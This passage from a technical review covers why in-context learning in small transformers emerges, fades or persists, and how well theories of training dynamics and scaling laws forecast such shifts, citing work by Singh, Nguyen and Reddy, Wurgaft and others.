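The team gave a, b and c 20 entries each and d 160, which makes d slower to learn, and set both μ₁ and α to 0.1. In the simulation, the model learns a, b and c first, so ICL appears. The remaining loss keeps pushing d towards its target. As d grows, the competition term drives a back to zero and ICL fades. When μ₁ is zero, perfect ICL leaves no remaining loss, so ICL lasts.

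The simulation reproduces the rise and fall, but the team built it to do that by choosing which lists to share, which would be slow and which strategy would win. More persuasively, CIWL gets slightly worse in the simulation just as ICL is almost complete, and the team found a similar blip when they went back to the transformer's loss curves.

The model also implies that, for ICL to last, the data would have to remove CIWL's long-run advantage, which is equivalent to setting μ₁ to zero. The team suspected that this advantage came from variation between drawings of the same character. ICL has to match the query to a different drawing, which could be any of 20, while CIWL only has to connect the query to one fixed label. So in an experiment, they made the matching drawing in the context identical to the query.

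ICL then appeared and persisted in the two-layer network, even though CIWL could still have solved the task. ICL also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network with feed-forward layers, but this comparison is less conclusive because ICL had not completely faded in the ordinary 12-layer run when training stopped. In text, a repeated word is often an exact match of this kind, which might help explain why language models mostly keep ICL, but the team did not test this.

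### How far the explanation reaches

The detailed account comes from very small networks on one labelling task, and even there it depends on the design. ICL failed to emerge in the two-layer networks when the team replaced the learned position encoding with either of two common alternatives. In one setting with feed-forward layers and only five drawings per class, ICL faded and later came back. The team said this made it hard to claim that any strategy was final in those networks, and used attention-only networks for the main analysis.

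The attention-only network is also not fully understood. In the 2024 experiments, the contributions of the induction heads roughly added up, but with 12,800 classes they did not. Sharpening the attention of a single layer 2 head improved that head's answers but often made the whole network worse. The team suggested that the heads store many associations in overlapping form (superposition), but called the evidence preliminary.

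This kind of analysis is much harder in a large language model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but has shifted over the past year towards work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour by AI systems and a concern that reading their outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is optimistic about studying the mechanisms and argues that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Clamping requires such understanding, because an experimenter must work out what a part does before supplying a perfect version of it.

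## Does studying training make emergent abilities predictable?

Studying training has made some changes of strategy in small networks predictable. The best forecasts come from settings where researchers already know which strategies compete and can calibrate a formula by training many networks. Forecasting when a large language model will gain or lose an ability is much harder. People also mean different things when they call an ability emergent.

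### Three meanings of emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They collected tasks on which models score near chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. On such tasks, a larger model's score is hard to predict from the scores of smaller ones.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models get larger, the score rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. The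 score seems to jump suddenly, although the share of correct tokens rose steadily.

Singh instead studies whether an ability appears suddenly during a single training run, in a network of fixed size. The phase change in the 2024 induction experiments appears in the training loss, which is a continuous measure, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create it. Sudden learning within a run can therefore be real, even when each part of the circuit would develop smoothly on its own.

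This does not settle the dispute about model size. The evidence in that dispute comes from comparing different models, and a metric could exaggerate the differences between them even if induction circuits do form suddenly during training. Jumps during training and jumps with size might also be connected. If larger models reach a phase change after less training, then among models trained for equally long, the ability would seem to emerge suddenly at a certain size. Singh's experiments did not test this, and they do not commit him to either side of the dispute.

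### Noisy scores and scaling laws

Some of Singh's work on measuring language models bears on the metric dispute. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Lovish Madaan, Singh and colleagues compared ten training runs of a model with 7 billion weights. Each run used 210 billion tokens and started from different random weights. Singh writes on his personal page that continuous metrics were often less noisy than the alternatives, which may make them more useful for comparing training choices, especially in small experiments. The team also tried methods from human testing, such as item response theory, which models how hard each question is, but these did not reduce the noise effectively.

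A continuous metric can be steadier than one that scores answers as right or wrong, because a tiny change in a model's probabilities can flip an answer. Schaeffer and Koyejo are among the co-authors, but the finding is about noise, and a metric can be less noisy whether or not the ability it measures arrives suddenly. Noise also matters for studying transience, because a researcher who sees a score dip between two checkpoints needs to know how much the score varies between otherwise identical runs before concluding that the model is losing an ability.

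For Llama 3, Singh worked on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data or computing budget. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the Llama team used these laws to forecast the largest model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. They first used small models to predict the probability that the largest model would give to the correct answers, then converted this into accuracy using a relationship fitted to the small models and the older Llama 2 models. The forecast covered a ten-thousandfold increase in computing and was only slightly too low.

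So a benchmark score can be predictable even when accuracy does not rise in a straight line. However, this method forecasts how well a finished model will do, not when an ability will appear during training or which strategy the model will use. Even a good forecast of loss could miss a switch from in-context learning to stored knowledge.

### Sudden or gradual learning of the same task

How a network stores its weights can also affect whether learning looks sudden. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified form of attention that leaves out the exponential step. They trained the network on linear regression, in which it has to infer a linear rule from examples in the input.

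An attention head normally uses separate matrices to make keys and queries. Only the product of the two matrices affects how a query is compared with a key, so theorists often merge them into one. Zhang and colleagues showed that merging them changes how the network learns. The loss falls in one abrupt drop with a merged matrix, but in stages with separate matrices, which are closer to those in practical models. Between stages, training slows near points where the loss is almost flat.

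The network performs principal component regression, which fits a rule using only the directions in which the inputs vary most, and it adds directions at each stage of training. A researcher who saw only the merged version might conclude that ICL is an all-or-nothing ability, even though the separate version acquires it in stages.

For the merged version, Zhang and colleagues also derived a formula for the whole course of learning, given certain datasets and starting weights. In those cases, one can calculate before training begins when the drop will come. This is a full forecast, but the network is simple and its training task requires ICL from the start, so no other strategy can replace ICL.

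### Why the data change the timing

In the thesis, Singh uses clamping to explain why some data delay the formation of an induction circuit. Adding more image classes or more labels delayed the phase change. The two delays look alike in the loss curve but have different causes.

The team trained the matching part of the circuit with the other parts supplied, then did the same for the copying part. More classes slowed only matching, perhaps because the network has to tell more images apart, while more labels slowed only copying. When the team supplied only the previous-token part and let the other two form together, both changes to the data caused a delay, and their effects were much harder to tell apart.

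Singh suggests that this could help with prediction, because each part learns much faster alone than the whole circuit does. A developer might test how a change in data affects the parts without waiting for a full training run to reach its phase change. One possible application he mentions is vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary fits more text into the same number of tokens, but it might make copying harder and cause induction heads to form later.

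These are proposals for forecasting, while the experiments explain delays the team had already observed. To make a forecast, someone would have to measure the parts under new conditions, predict when the phase change will happen, and then train the full network to check. The clearest advance prediction in Singh's joint work is about an outcome rather than a date. The model of strategy coopetition implied that ICL would last if CIWL lost its long-run advantage, and ICL did last when the team made the matching images identical.

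A more recent paper by Confavreux and colleagues has "learning dynamics" in its title but does not fill this gap. They mostly use the phrase for what happens as a trained language model receives more examples, in its prompt or through fine-tuning. They gave Llama3-8B pairs of numbers to sort into two classes separated by a straight line. From the model's early mistakes in context, they correctly predicted which angles of the line would be easiest for it, but they did not predict when an ability would appear in pre-training. In a side result on fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of inputs with the same label kept becoming more alike even after performance had levelled off.

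### A race between memorising and matching

Nguyen and Reddy (2024) made a forecast and tested it in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*. They used a transformer with one attention layer followed by feed-forward layers, and a dataset of K items, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Every input contained N labelled items and then repeated one of them without its label. The network could label the repeated item either by finding its match in the context or by memorising all K labels.

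With N at 100, networks memorised when K was well below about 10,000 and learned in context when it was well above. Nguyen and Reddy found that the networks that learned in context also had enough capacity to memorise, and that the outcome depended on which strategy formed first.

In their simplified model, the attention head does the matching, the feed-forward layers do the memorising, and the two add their scores together. As the feed-forward layers memorise more, less error remains for the attention head to correct, so it learns more slowly. Let c₁ be the average probability that the feed-forward layers alone give to the wrong label. It starts near one half and falls as they memorise. ICL forms at the time t when

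2 ∫₀ᵗ c₁ dt′ ≈ N √(2π) · e^(−β₀)

Here β₀ is the head's initial tendency to attend to matching items. The left side is the total pressure to learn in context so far, and the right side is the amount needed. If the feed-forward layers finish memorising before the total reaches that amount, ICL never forms.

To forecast the threshold in K, Nguyen and Reddy needed to know how the total available pressure depends on K. They trained feed-forward networks separately and found that it grows roughly as K^0.7. This implies that the threshold should grow as N^1.43, where N is the number of items in the context, so doubling N should multiply the threshold by about 2.7. When they trained full transformers with different values of N, the measured exponent was 1.41.

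They also predicted that ICL would often fail to develop if every context had equal numbers of the two labels. When labels are random, the correct one is slightly more likely to be in the majority, and this bias pushes the head towards copying labels with the right sign. Equal numbers remove this bias. In the experiment, many more networks did fail to develop ICL. This is good evidence for the theory, because few people would have expected such a small change in the data to matter so much.

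Individual runs are harder to forecast than averages. The waiting time depends exponentially on β₀, which is random at the start, so a few networks take far longer than the rest. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks close to the threshold, varying only the random starting point, and most either developed ICL fairly early or never did. Even with a correct theory, a developer may therefore be able to predict only the odds for a single expensive training run, unless they can measure the relevant starting conditions.

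The theory is less helpful for explaining why Singh's networks lose ICL. In Nguyen and Reddy's transformer, ICL faded when they penalised large weights more heavily in the attention head than in the feed-forward layers, whereas in the Omniglot experiments a moderate penalty on all the weights had prevented fading. Nguyen and Reddy note that the effects of a penalty on the whole network are hard to separate. They also treat the two strategies as independent circuits that interact only through the loss, but Singh and colleagues found that ICL and CIWL share much of layer 2. Both accounts may be right about their own networks, but one cannot simply apply the formula to Singh's.

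### Trading loss against complexity

Other researchers try to predict the change of strategy without describing the circuits. They start from the idea that training favours simple solutions early and more accurate ones later, even if they are more complex.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* applies this idea to transformers trained on 1 to 32,768 regression tasks, or on an unlimited supply. A network can learn a general method that works on any such task, or a specialised one that uses the examples only to identify which stored task they come from. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks approached the general method and then moved to the specialised one. With 362 or more, they kept using the general method until training ended.

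The explanation borrows from Bayesian statistics. After n examples, the specialised solution becomes preferable when

n · Δloss > log n · Δcomplexity

where Δloss is its advantage in loss and Δcomplexity is its disadvantage in complexity. Since n grows faster than log n, the loss eventually matters more. To take made-up numbers, if Δcomplexity is 20 and Δloss is 0.01, the preference switches at about 20,000 examples. If Δloss is only 0.001, it switches at about 250,000. Adding tasks makes the general method nearly as accurate as the specialised one, so the switch should come later.

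Measurements of the trained networks partly supported this. The estimated complexity of the specialised solution rose with the number of tasks and passed that of the general solution around the point where transience began, but it unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks. The formula also implies that the general solution should always give way to the specialised one eventually, yet networks trained on many tasks showed no sign of this change. They may have needed more training, or gradient descent may differ from Bayesian inference in some important way. The theory explains the order of events but does not predict when the switch will happen.

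Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, came closer to giving a date. They studied linear regression, a classification task adapted from Nguyen and Reddy, and a task in which the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn. In each case they wrote down the ideal memorising strategy and the ideal general one, and treated the network's output as a weighted average of the two. For a network trained for T steps, the weights come from

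log-odds of memorising = γ · T^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC

ΔL is the memorising strategy's advantage in loss, and ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity, which the team estimated by compressing the code and data each strategy needs. Of the three remaining adjustable numbers, α and γ control how quickly evidence for memorising builds up, and the third, inside ΔC, controls how heavily complexity counts.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted these three numbers to checkpoints from 11 training runs, then predicted the networks' outputs under conditions they had left out. The predictions closely matched the actual outputs, even though the method did not use the networks' weights. In the linear regression experiments, which varied network width and input length, the predictions accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the outputs.

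Setting the log-odds to zero gives the time at which memorising overtakes the general strategy:

T\* = (ΔC / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

This time should grow faster than the number of training tasks, and it did in the urn experiments. The last two switches came later than predicted, which the team linked to how they lowered the learning rate during training. The formula also suggests why the general strategy can last, since T\* approaches infinity as ΔL approaches zero. Similarly, Singh and colleagues had found that ICL persisted when they removed CIWL's advantage.

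Of these theories, this one comes closest to forecasting a new curve, but it requires knowing the competing strategies in advance. Singh and colleagues did not identify CIWL until 2025, so a forecast based on their 2023 account might have been right about when the decline would happen but wrong about what the network would do afterwards.

Rules of thumb about size do not transfer easily either. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider feed-forward layers made networks memorise more, but in the Omniglot experiments, ICL lasted longer when the vectors at each position were wider. The two teams widened different parts of the network, so a forecaster would need to know which part of a model is growing, not just that it is getting bigger.
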